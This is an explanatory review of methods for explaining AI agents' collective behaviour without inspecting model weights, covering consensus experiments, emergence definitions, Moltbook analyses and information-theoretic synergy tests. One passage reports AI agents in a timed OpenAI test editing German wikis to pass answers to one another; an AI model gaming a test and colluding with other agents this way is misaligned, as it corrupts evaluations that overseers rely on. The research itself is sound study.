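# Explaining the collective behaviour of AI agents without inspecting model weights

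## What is being explained, and what can be seen from outside

The collective behaviour of AI agents is what a group of AI programs does when its members react to one another. The group may settle on a shared convention, keep prices high, spread an error or split into camps, even though nobody designed any member to do so. Researchers can look for the cause inside the models, in the weights, which are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. They can also work from outside, by studying the messages agents exchange and how an agent's answers change with its input, and by experimenting on the running group. The outside methods come largely from physics, economics, ecology and the social sciences, which have long had to explain crowds and markets without direct access to people's thoughts.

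*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes a small experiment with fifty copies of one large language model (LLM), a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. Half the copies started with the opinion "k" and half with the opinion "z", both meaningless labels. At each step, a script picked one copy at random, showed it the current opinions of the other forty-nine, listed under random names, and asked it to choose which opinion to support. The copies kept no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers also swapped the two labels at random throughout, so that a slight preference for one letter would not influence the outcome. Each run stopped when all the copies agreed, or after each had answered about ten times on average.

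With Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the strongest models of the day, the fifty copies all agreed by the end of every one of the twenty runs. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, they never did. The instructions did not tell the copies to agree, although the prompt described the other copies as "friends". De Marzo and colleagues tried other wordings, some without the word "friends", and the most advanced models hardly changed their behaviour.

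An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an LLM agent into the model and a harness, the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps track of the current state. In the k-and-z experiment, the harness does little more than print a list and read back a letter. Van Duijn and colleagues also expect an agent to adapt to feedback, and by that standard copies without memory barely qualify as agents. The experiment still shows that a group pattern can appear without memory or planning.

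A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents whose outputs become one another's inputs, together with the rules and channels that connect them. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, put this in general form. Each agent *i* has an internal state hᵢ, which in the experiment is just its letter. An exchange function φ takes everyone's current state and determines what information dᵢ reaches each agent:

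(d₁, …, dₙ) = φ(h₁, …, hₙ)

The agent then forms its next state from that information and from whatever it observes of its environment, eᵢ:

next hᵢ = fᵢ(eᵢ, dᵢ)

For the fifty copies, fᵢ is the language model, and φ is the rule that every copy appears on every other copy's list. Only fᵢ depends on the model's weights, and much of the case for working from outside relies on that difference.

A *group measure* is a number that describes the whole system. De Marzo and colleagues use the average opinion, m = (N₊ − N₋)/N, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of agents supporting each option and N is the size of the group. Its absolute value, C = |m|, is the level of agreement. It is 0 for an even split, 0.6 for a split of forty to ten, and 1 for unanimity. *Emergent behaviour* is a pattern in a group measure that arises from interaction and that tests of single agents do not reveal. For example, asking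 one copy to pick a letter does not show that fifty interacting copies will agree on one.

### In what sense the pattern is emergent

"Emergence" has a reputation for vagueness, and the philosopher Mark Bedau tried to define it more precisely. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts, the starting conditions and any outside influences, but only by simulation. Bedau's standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Someone has to run the game to find out whether a five-cell pattern called the R pentomino will grow forever, and it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

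Strong emergence is the idea that a whole has causal powers that its parts do not explain. Bedau thought this "uncomfortably like magic" and found no thriving research programme that relied on it. According to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025), scientists who use the word "emergence" almost always mean weak emergence.

Weak emergence has critics too. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that the modeller Joshua Epstein saw the definition as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the parts and the whole, and that the philosopher Jessica Wilson objected that a test based on what people cannot derive describes the limits of knowledge, not the system. Bedau holds that only the existence of a derivation shorter than simulation matters, whether or not anyone has found it, so if none exists, even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the system.

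Under that strict definition, the fifty copies' tendency to agree is not weakly emergent, although the letter they settle on is. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, excludes any property that can be derived by a short cut, such as a formula. Once De Marzo and colleagues had measured how strongly a copy follows a majority, they could use an equation from the physics of magnets to predict whether a group of such copies should come to agree. No formula predicts whether k or z will win a particular run, because that depends on which copies happen to answer when. Bedau allows for degrees, and the looser definition given earlier covers both the tendency to agree and the winning letter. The looser definition is more useful for AI agents, because a group pattern still needs explaining after somebody finds a formula for it.

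Szabo and Teo (2015), in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, define emergence by subtraction. They take every state that a system can reach when its agents interact, remove those the agents could produce without interacting, and look for emergent properties in what remains. A weakness of this approach is that it excludes unanimity in the k-and-z group, because fifty agents tossing coins in separate rooms could all land on the same letter, even though the chance is about two in a quadrillion. The interacting group differs in how often it reaches unanimity, and showing this requires probabilities and a comparison group in which no agent sees any other.

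### Three levels of outside access

*Outside access* is whatever an investigator can use without the weights. It comes in three levels, and they support different claims.

| Access | What the investigator does | In the k-and-z group | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs only | Reads the record of messages and actions | Plots the share of copies choosing k over time | Description: what pattern occurred |
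| Queries to the agents | Gives single agents chosen inputs and records the answers | Shows a copy made-up lists with anywhere from 0 to 49 names behind k | Prediction: what a group of such agents will do under given rules |
| Control of the running system | Changes rules, members or messages and runs the group again | Hides half of each list, or fixes the order in which copies answer | Cause: what produced the pattern |

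Logs are the easiest evidence to obtain and to overinterpret. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue that observation alone cannot isolate a cause, because a record from a live system mixes the effects of platform features, model similarity, human intervention and timing. A log that happens to span a rule change may support a causal argument, but only with assumptions about what else changed at the same time.

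Querying the agents removes some of that uncertainty. The procedure in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) treats the model as a black box and assumes nothing about how it updates. The investigator tells an agent that its neighbours hold some opinion between 0 and 100, repeats this across the range, and fits a line to the agent's revised opinions. The slope measures how much the agent's opinion shifts when its neighbours' opinion does. The investigator can use the slope in a forecast for a whole group, provided that agents in the live system respond as they did when queried.

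Only controlled experiments can show whether that proviso holds. Pierucci and colleagues propose varying one feature at a time: who can see what, the order of turns, the length of memory, or the mix of models. A feature is more likely to be part of the cause if the pattern changes along with it, and less likely if the pattern stays the same.

### Why work from outside

Researchers often have no choice but to study AI systems from outside. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observed in *Machine behaviour* that companies keep the code, structure and training data of the most widely used systems secret, so outsiders frequently see only inputs and outputs. They added that even when the code is available, it may be of little use for predicting behaviour, because programs can behave in new ways when they meet other programs or a changing environment. De Marzo and colleagues used the same procedure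 on closed model families, including Claude and GPT, and on Llama, which is open.

A second obstacle is that the agents may have different owners. The general case for Ferrarotti and colleagues is a population of independent agents, each with its own goals and no particular reason to teach or learn from the others. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from agents that pursue their own users' interests even when these conflict. A marketplace operator may see every bid but have no right to inspect the bidders, and an owner who cooperates can give access only to their own agent. Ferrarotti and colleagues describe "black boxes within black boxes" because both the models and their interaction are opaque.

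The most basic reason is the exchange function φ, which Pierucci and colleagues say includes who can address whom, which outputs are visible and with what delay, whether agents act in turn or all at once, what they retain from earlier exchanges, and which tools and scoring rules they interact through. People choose these things when they build the system, and no model's weights record them, but they can decide the outcome. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) reports experiments in which agents on a network tried to agree on a colour. Letting agents message a single neighbour privately made agreement across the whole network less likely. When groups of the model Mistral Large failed, most agents already matched the majority of their neighbours and had no reason to change colour, so the network stayed divided into local groups. Even complete knowledge of Mistral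 Large would not have been enough to predict this without knowing the messaging rules. Whether an explanation also needs the models' internals is a separate question.

### Where the approach comes from

A group's pattern of behaviour can mislead people about its members. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) laid out 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order along a line and supposed that each wanted at least half of its eight nearest neighbours to be of its own kind. Dissatisfied ones moved to a spot that met the demand. The line became far more segregated than any member's preference required. Schelling concluded that individual incentives do not correspond simply to collective results, and that one usually cannot infer motives from the aggregate pattern. So if logs show every agent in a market charging a high price, an investigator with no other evidence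 cannot conclude that any agent aimed at high prices.

Schelling's paper also describes thresholds. If members of both groups will accept being a minority of as little as 25 per cent, any mixture between 25 and 75 per cent lasts, while a more uneven one loses all of its minority. Near either threshold, a small difference in the starting mixture can therefore decide whether the groups stay mixed.

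Researchers in complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, turned such exercises into a method. Epstein's slogan for it, which Pierucci and colleagues adopt, is that a pattern remains unexplained until someone has grown it in a simulation from local rules. Growing a pattern shows that certain rules are enough to produce it, but different rules might have produced it in the real system.

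Rahwan and colleagues applied the outside view to AI. They borrowed four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual acquires it, what function sustains it, and how it evolved. They wanted researchers to ask these questions about single machines, collectives of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people, using randomised experiments and population statistics as basic tools. They also noted that most work on collectives had dealt with very simple members, and that it was unclear what would change with more sophisticated ones.

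LLM agents have made that gap pressing, and several groups published research programmes for filling it in 2026. Ferrarotti and colleagues note that language models start with extensive knowledge of how people behave in groups, whereas earlier research mostly studied programs that learned from scratch by trial and reward. A group pattern may therefore come from what the models bring or from the setting, much as psychologists have long debated whether behaviour comes from the person or the situation. Ferrarotti and colleagues call for a theory that covers both, methods of causal inference, measures from information theory that track how knowledge and behaviour spread, and a sociology of machines that does not assume machines behave like people. Both influences already appear in the k-and-z results, where the outcome at fifty copies depends on the model and, for some models, the outcome also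 depends on the number of copies.

Pierucci and colleagues call for a method closer to laboratory practice. They use the term "agentic microphysics" for the study of local exchanges in which one agent's output becomes another's input. A researcher picks a collective risk, writes down which local rules might be enough to produce it, builds a small system with those rules, and varies them to see when the pattern appears. The researcher also tests remedies in the same system, and finally compares the results with data from deployed systems. This comparison is the weakest part of the programme so far, since Pierucci and colleagues concede that validation remains the central problem for simulations of this kind.

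*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a group's performance by that of a single agent given the same amount of computation, because a group can perform better merely by using more. Lee and colleagues would call a population a society only if it has individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large membership in sustained contact, and they judge that no existing system fully meets these criteria. Fifty identical copies with no goals of their own certainly do not, which limits how far the result applies to agents with rival owners but matters less for method. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) makes a more modest claim that researchers can test now, which is that if repeated interaction produces patterns that do not reduce to individual behaviour, those patterns deserve study in their own right.

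### What an explanation has to deliver

A line in the prompt telling every copy to agree would easily reproduce unanimity, but it would explain nothing about copies that received no such line. Pierucci and colleagues therefore require an account to generate the pattern, identify the process responsible, and support that process with evidence from real use. In practice, an explanation made without inspecting the weights needs a mechanism, a prediction that could turn out false, and a statement of the range of cases it covers.

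The mechanism has to connect local exchanges to the group measure. In the k-and-z group, chance soon breaks the even split. The next copy to answer sees a slight majority and is slightly more likely to join it. If it does, the following copy sees a larger majority. If the majority influences the answers strongly enough relative to their randomness, it grows until every copy agrees. Otherwise, majorities keep dissolving, as they did with Claude 3 Haiku.

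An explanation of group behaviour is of little value until it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. *Physics of Agents* (2026) models each agent's probability of holding an opinion as depending on its assigned persona, the question and the opinions of the agents connected to it. The model then forecasts group behaviour on questions and types of network that were not used to fit it, and it could have failed on either. Its forecasts were substantially better than standard baselines, though it reproduced the overall spread of group outcomes only approximately.

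Accounts most often leave out the range of conditions in which their explanation holds. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that spontaneous agreement becomes practically unattainable above about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The reason for the limit is unsettled. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces it to the step at which a model estimates the size of the majority from a long list of names, but De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks. The options also matter. When De Marzo and colleagues replaced the letters with "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the usual majority-following pattern broke down, and swapping the labels did not restore it. The explanation holds for choices between labels that carry no meaning for the model, and groups deciding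 about anything else need to be measured separately.

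## Checking that the pattern comes from the agents

In the k-and-z experiment, a script ran all fifty copies, so no outsider could insert an answer. On the open internet, a striking pattern in agents' logs may come from people posting through the agents, from instructions the platform gives every agent, from chance, or from careless counting. Investigators need to rule these out before looking for a mechanism in the agents' effects on one another.

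Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how difficult it is to check that a pattern comes from the agents. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment on one another's posts and vote. They run on OpenClaw, open-source software that stays active on an owner's computer and wakes the agent at set intervals, a cycle called the heartbeat. Within days, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Many observers took this for emergent machine intelligence.

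### People behind the accounts

There were early reasons for doubt. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and the news site 404 Media reported that a flaw let people post as any agent they liked. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from the timing of posts which agents had people prompting them. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person may tell it to post at any moment. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

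CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Suppose an agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the CoV is about 0.18. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 12 and 3.8 hours. The average is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 4.9 hours, so the CoV is about 1.2. Li treated CoVs below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, CoVs above 1.0 as a sign of human influence, and those in between as ambiguous.

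Li's data cover 55,932 authors over the platform's first fourteen days. Of these, 9,838 had written the five posts needed for a score, and the other 82 per cent remain unclassified. Among the scored authors, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous and 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. The earliest posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from authors with irregular timing. The first anti-human post came from an ambiguous author, but Li attributed the theme to people because its share of posts fell about sevenfold after a shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Talk of "my human" echoed the platform's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. The origin of talk about secret languages remained unclear. No theme began with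 an agent that looked clearly autonomous, which undercuts the headlines. The fall after the shutdown is weaker evidence, because talk of "my human" also fell almost fourfold and Li did not attribute that theme to people.

A low CoV is better evidence of a schedule than a high CoV is of human involvement. An agent that checks Moltbook exactly every four hours and posts on a random share *p* of its visits has an expected CoV of √(1 − *p*). If it posts on half its visits, its CoV is about 0.71, which Li would call ambiguous. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its visits to have a CoV below 0.5. A program that posts at completely random moments has a CoV of about 1.

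In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still running in March and found irregular timing in 99 of them. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. These figures include comments, which Li left out because agents may reply at once when somebody mentions them, but they show that programs also work in bursts. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that Moltbook shortened the heartbeat from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February, in the middle of the period Li's data covers, so even an agent that followed the heartbeat exactly would have changed its rhythm.

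Regular timing does not show that an agent's ideas are its own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent can post on schedule for weeks while promoting whatever its owner chose.

### What the shutdown can show

Li had no set of posts known to come from human prompting, and timing showed no relation to promotional wording or the type of owner account. The method's main support therefore came from the shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and every login stopped working, so owners had to log their agents in again. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li took this as confirmation that timing separates agents operated by hand from those that run by themselves.

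The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because every agent needed its owner to bring it back. An owner watching Moltbook closely would do so early, whether they wrote the agent's posts or left it alone, so the order of return may reflect only how closely owners were watching. Li's figures also support opposite conclusions. Over 3 to 6 February as a whole, the share of autonomous-looking authors rose to 47.9 per cent, from 9.2 per cent around the time of the breach. Li explained this rise by supposing that heartbeat agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the human-operated ones.

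The outage may even have made some regular agents score as irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for a week, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of about 1.2. Li describes discarding gaps of under a second but not the gap left by the outage. That gap would appear in the record of any agent that posted both before and after the outage, probably including many of those that returned early.

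Timing gives stronger evidence when it links accounts to one another. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of Li's data, almost all of them on 5 February. On the 877 posts where two or more of these accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents are unlikely to comment so close together, so a shared script is the most likely explanation, but the wording varied enough that Li could not rule out several operators.

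It is still unclear whether most agents decided what they wrote or their users did. Lee and colleagues judge that researchers cannot use public traces alone to separate an agent's own decisions from its user's prompting. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) makes no claim about who wrote what, for similar reasons. To settle the question, researchers would need to study agents whose prompts they can see, as Li proposes.

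### What the platform tells its agents

Even without human prompting, Moltbook's agents have a common source of behaviour, because each one downloads a checklist from the platform at every heartbeat and works through it. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived versions of the instruction files and compared behaviour before and after six changes. A comment limit introduced at the end of January had no visible effect, but behaviour shifted more after the other five changes.

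| Date in 2026 | Change in the instructions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
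| 25 February | Puzzles to verify new posts, and looser rules on following | Daily posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with advice not to post merely because time had passed | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Instructions can produce patterns that look like social behaviour. One community, "general", held 63.4 per cent of all posts. Every sample post in the instruction files used "general" as its destination, and automated messages for creating crypto tokens made up 64.1 per cent of the community's content, so the concentration may not mean that agents are drawn to popular places.

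No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison, so the effects in the table need the same scrutiny as any other pattern. Posting of every kind fell at the same time as the cryptocurrency ban, and cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts only went from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so the ban probably had less effect than the table suggests. The limits on new agents allowed three posts and twenty comments on the first day. After the limits were introduced, new agents averaged 3.57 posts, above the limit, and fewer than one comment, far below it. The limits therefore cannot explain most of the fall in new agents' activity. A more likely cause is the wave of token-creating accounts that arrived the next day. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, counted 356,389 token posts on 9 February, 96 per cent of everything posted that day.

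### Heavy tails and how to fit them

For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed Moltbook for just over eight months, until 6 October. They collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Before analysing the data, they removed posts that spammers had flooded with comments. They counted a post as flooded if its comments were repetitive or came mostly from a few accounts. These posts were only 0.8 per cent of the total but held about ten million comments, roughly half of those collected.

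Much of what remained looks human. The numbers of comments per post, posts per community and subscribers per community all have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Attention also fades as a post ages. De Marzo and colleagues found that the proportion by which a post's comment count grew each half-hour fell roughly as 1/age, as earlier researchers had found on Twitter. The fitted exponent is −1.23, so a post's proportional growth rate at ten hours is about a seventeenth of its rate at one hour, compared with a tenth under an exact 1/age law.

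The clearest departure from human behaviour concerns approval:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

A discussion with ten times as many comments gets about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, but about ten times as many on Reddit, where the exponent is close to 1. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations and rejected them all:

- Downvotes might hide approval in large discussions, but they make up only 0.31 per cent of votes.
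- Votes might follow the author's reputation, but the exponent stays below 1 among authors of similar standing.
- Upvotes might stop arriving before comments do, but both are almost complete after a day, and comparing posts at the same age leaves the exponent at about 0.67.
- Large discussions might grow through argument, but disagreement does not reduce upvotes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that the heartbeat checklist told agents to comment long before it told them to upvote. That could explain why upvotes are scarce, but a uniform reluctance to upvote would lower the count by the same proportion in discussions of every size, leaving the exponent at 1. The reason the exponent differs from 1 is still unknown.

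Researchers often describe heavy tails as power laws, in which the probability of a value *x* falls as x^(−α) above some minimum. To fit one, they choose the minimum, xₘ, and find the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For continuous data with *n* values in the tail, the estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ / xₘ)

For Moltbook posts with at least 100 comments, α is 2.22. If the power law held exactly, posts with more than 1,000 comments would be about 17 times rarer than posts with more than 100.

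Estimating the exponent α always gives a number, whether or not the data follow a power law. A straight line on logarithmic axes is not proof either, because other distributions look almost straight over a limited range. Researchers therefore have to compare the fit with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution, which arises when many random factors multiply together. De Marzo and colleagues made this comparison and found that comments per post during the launch were consistent with a clean power law, with α of about 2.0. Over the full eight months, a lognormal or a power law with a cutoff fitted better, so a clean power law reported in February would have described only the launch rush.

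Researchers can also over-claim after fitting a distribution. De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could spread through Moltbook without having to pass any threshold, which is a known result for networks where the number of contacts per member follows certain power laws. But the distributions they fitted count comments, posts and subscribers, not contacts per agent, so the warning needs separate evidence.

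Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, was more cautious about such patterns. In the platform's first three and a half days, activity was heavy-tailed and short chains of replies linked most agents, but Holtz noted that both patterns occur in networks with no real social exchange. Holtz found little conversation, as 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates of others. Price and colleagues found that early accounts had received far more upvotes than late ones. This would be expected if popular accounts tend to become more popular, but early accounts also had more time to collect upvotes, and the totals are not adjusted for that.

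### One curve, several mechanisms

The comments under a post form a tree, since agents can reply to the post or to one another. Its depth *d* is the length of the longest chain of replies, and its width *w* is the largest number of comments at any one level. De Marzo and colleagues divided both by √n, where *n* is the number of comments, and plotted one against the other. Depth fell as width rose, with an exponent of −0.97. Researchers had found the same inverse relation in human discussions on Reddit and Twitter.

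A critical branching process, in which each comment attracts one reply on average, also produces this relation, but Moltbook discussions don't fit that model. Under it, depth and width would each grow as n^0.5. On Moltbook, depth grows only as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1. Larger discussions hardly get deeper and instead collect more replies to the original post. The median depth is 3, even though the analysis covers only discussions with at least 25 comments.

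Shallow threads can also produce the curve, as an invented example shows. One discussion has 25 comments, depth 3 and width 20, and another has 100 comments, depth 3 and width 80. Dividing by √n gives depths of 0.6 and 0.3 and widths of 4 and 8. The scaled depth halves as the scaled width doubles, although the real depth is the same in both. Here the inverse relation comes from the division by √n, whereas in a branching process it comes from growth in both directions, so a matching curve does not identify the mechanism. De Marzo and colleagues could tell the two apart only by testing a prediction that differs between them.

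Heavy tails pose the same problem, and a case outside Moltbook shows one way to solve it. In May and June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test run by OpenAI discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis, and used the pages to pass answers to one another. A few pages attracted many agents and most attracted hardly any. The usual explanation for such a tail is preferential attachment, in which newcomers favour whatever is already popular. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, suspected instead that agents picked pages from the list of recent edits, where busy pages take up more lines.

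Popular pages are usually visible ones, so the researchers varied one factor while holding the other steady. Among pages with similar numbers of past visitors, an agent was eight times as likely to choose a page that filled ten lines of the list as one that filled a single line. When visibility was similar, the chance roughly doubled once a page had a few authors and then stayed flat, even at fifty. In a simulation where agents either started a page or picked a random line from the last 100 edits, 2.8 per cent of pages gathered at least 20 agents, close to the 3.1 per cent of real pages that did. That match is weak evidence on its own, so the case for recency depends on the comparison that separated it from popularity. Nobody logged what the agents actually read, which limits that case.

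### Norms, rewards and socialisation

Some studies of Moltbook report that agents form norms and respond to rewards, while others find that agents barely influence one another. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. For example, Price and colleagues put reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run both ways, at about 1 per cent, while Holtz found almost 20 per cent. Holtz counted replies to comments as well as to posts and covered only Moltbook's first days.

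Feng and colleagues looked for norms by grouping similar posts within each community and asking a language model whether each group showed a clear convention. Of 189 communities, 68.8 per cent had at least one such group. This method detects recurring formats, which a script can produce without any agent learning from another. Messages that create tokens made up 57.2 per cent of all posts in the data. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, they found 886 posts discussing the token messages, of which 305 objected to them. These objections are better evidence of a norm, but Feng and colleagues did not measure whether objecting changed anyone's behaviour.

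Feng and colleagues concluded that upvotes encourage posting because, among the agents with the highest scores, about 60 per cent of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. But if votes had no effect and fell at random, about half would come after it on average. The launch crowd may also have given early posts more votes, which would raise this share. Feng and colleagues also found that 71 per cent of agents wrote less in keeping with their stated persona after their most upvoted post. But agents drifted from their personas over time anyway, so the votes need not be the cause.

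*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether the scores agents' posts receive change what the agents write about. The researchers divided each agent's posts into successive batches and checked whether each batch moved towards the topics and wording of the previous batch's best-scoring posts and away from those of its worst. As a baseline, they repeated the check with the scores reassigned at random. The results were almost the same with real and random scores, and both were centred on zero. Agents' later writing also did not move towards the posts they had commented on.

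Both findings can be true, because an agent could post more after a success without changing its subject. Li and colleagues' result is more secure, since it has a baseline for chance. But it does not show that the underlying models cannot learn from feedback, because many agents may never have looked at any. The heartbeat checklist had no step for reading replies to an agent's own posts until March, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads.

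Agents that do not converge early may still do so later. Li and colleagues found that the variety of posts stayed about the same from day to day during the first weeks. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) followed 30,076 regularly active agents over almost five months and found that individual agents' output tended to become less varied and slightly more like that of others, though some agents did not follow this trend. Interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53 found that the owners of more varied agents tended to supply broader material and revise it when the output grew repetitive. The study cannot establish that the owners' efforts kept the agents varied, but it gives researchers a reason to check whether people are behind diversity as well as viral posts.

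## Testing whether the group is more than its members

Once investigators have traced a pattern to the agents, they can ask whether the group works as a unit or its members are only acting at the same time. Ten agents that ignore one another can produce similar totals to ten that constantly adjust to one another. To tell these cases apart from records of behaviour alone, investigators can use information theory, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

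### Information that no single agent carries

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. For two quantities X and Y,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of values. Here p(x, y) is the probability of the combination, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each value on its own. If X and Y are independent, the ratio is always 1, so its logarithm and the sum are both 0. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out that, conversely, mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent. Mutual information can therefore detect relationships that correlation misses.

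Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and Y is whether they differ. Y is equally likely to be yes or no, so there is 1 bit to learn. Seeing one coin does not help predict Y, because the other is still equally likely to match it. Each coin alone carries 0 bits about Y, but the two together carry 1 bit. An analyst who studied the coins one at a time would conclude that neither was related to Y.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, used this case, known as exclusive-or or XOR, to introduce *partial information decomposition*. The method splits what two sources jointly reveal about a target into four parts:

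I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, as when two agents repeat the same message. Unique information is available from only one of them. *Synergy* is information that the sources carry jointly and neither carries alone, like the coins' 1 bit. What a source reveals by itself is the redundant part plus its own unique part:

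I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique₁
I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique₂

An older measure, interaction information, gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains, so a system with plenty of both could score zero. The decomposition measures them separately, but it has three equations and four unknowns, so the analyst has to add a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer define it as the smallest amount of information that any source gives about each outcome, averaged over the outcomes. Synergy can then be calculated by subtraction.

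### Three tests for a group of agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) turned these ideas into tests for groups of LLM agents. Each test measures how well the agents' present actions predict what happens next.

The pair test, which Riedl calls emergence capacity, uses two agents' current actions as the sources and their joint next actions as the target. Riedl computes the synergy for every pair, 45 of them in a group of ten, and takes the median. The test does not require a group measure, but it misses synergy that exists only among three or more agents. The median can also hide a few closely linked pairs.

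The whole-minus-parts score comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. If V is a group measure and Xₖ is the action of agent *k*,

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

Rosas and colleagues illustrate it with a group whose members are each either 0 or 1. The members change at random, except that the group tends to keep its parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd). If parity stays the same in nine steps out of ten, the current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next one. No single member's state gives any information about the next parity, so S is 0.53. When V is computed from the same data as the agents' states, a positive S is enough to establish synergy.

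A negative S is inconclusive because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. Suppose ten agents all display the same letter and keep it, so each carries the same 1 bit about the group's future, and that they also preserve a parity that provides another bit, which no agent carries alone. The group carries 2 bits and the agents' individual information adds up to 10 bits, so S is −8 even though there is 1 bit of synergy.

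*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding the shared information back. In the example, nine of the ten subtractions were surplus, so adding 9 to −8 gives the right answer of 1. The correction raised the average score of real schools of ten fish from −0.01 to 0.98, and that of tightly bound simulated flocks from −1.39 to 0.66. The drawback is that the analyst must again choose a definition of redundancy, which the uncorrected score doesn't require.

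The triplet test measures how much three agents jointly reveal about the next value of the group measure, I₃, and how much of that the best pair among them already reveals:

G₃ = I₃ − (information from the best pair)

A positive G₃ shows that no pair has all the information the triplet has, but the extra information need not be synergy. If three agents each have a different bit, the triplet has 3 bits and the best pair has 2, so G₃ is 1 without any synergy. The test also misses structure that needs four or more agents.

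These tests set a narrow standard for emergence. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information, and perfectly synchronised members can provide only redundant information. By that standard, fifty copies that all settled on "k" show no emergence, although they would not have settled on it without seeing one another's choices. A group's behaviour can therefore result from interaction even if the group fails every synergy test.

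### The guessing game

Riedl tried the tests on a game that psychologists had used with people. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many players there are.

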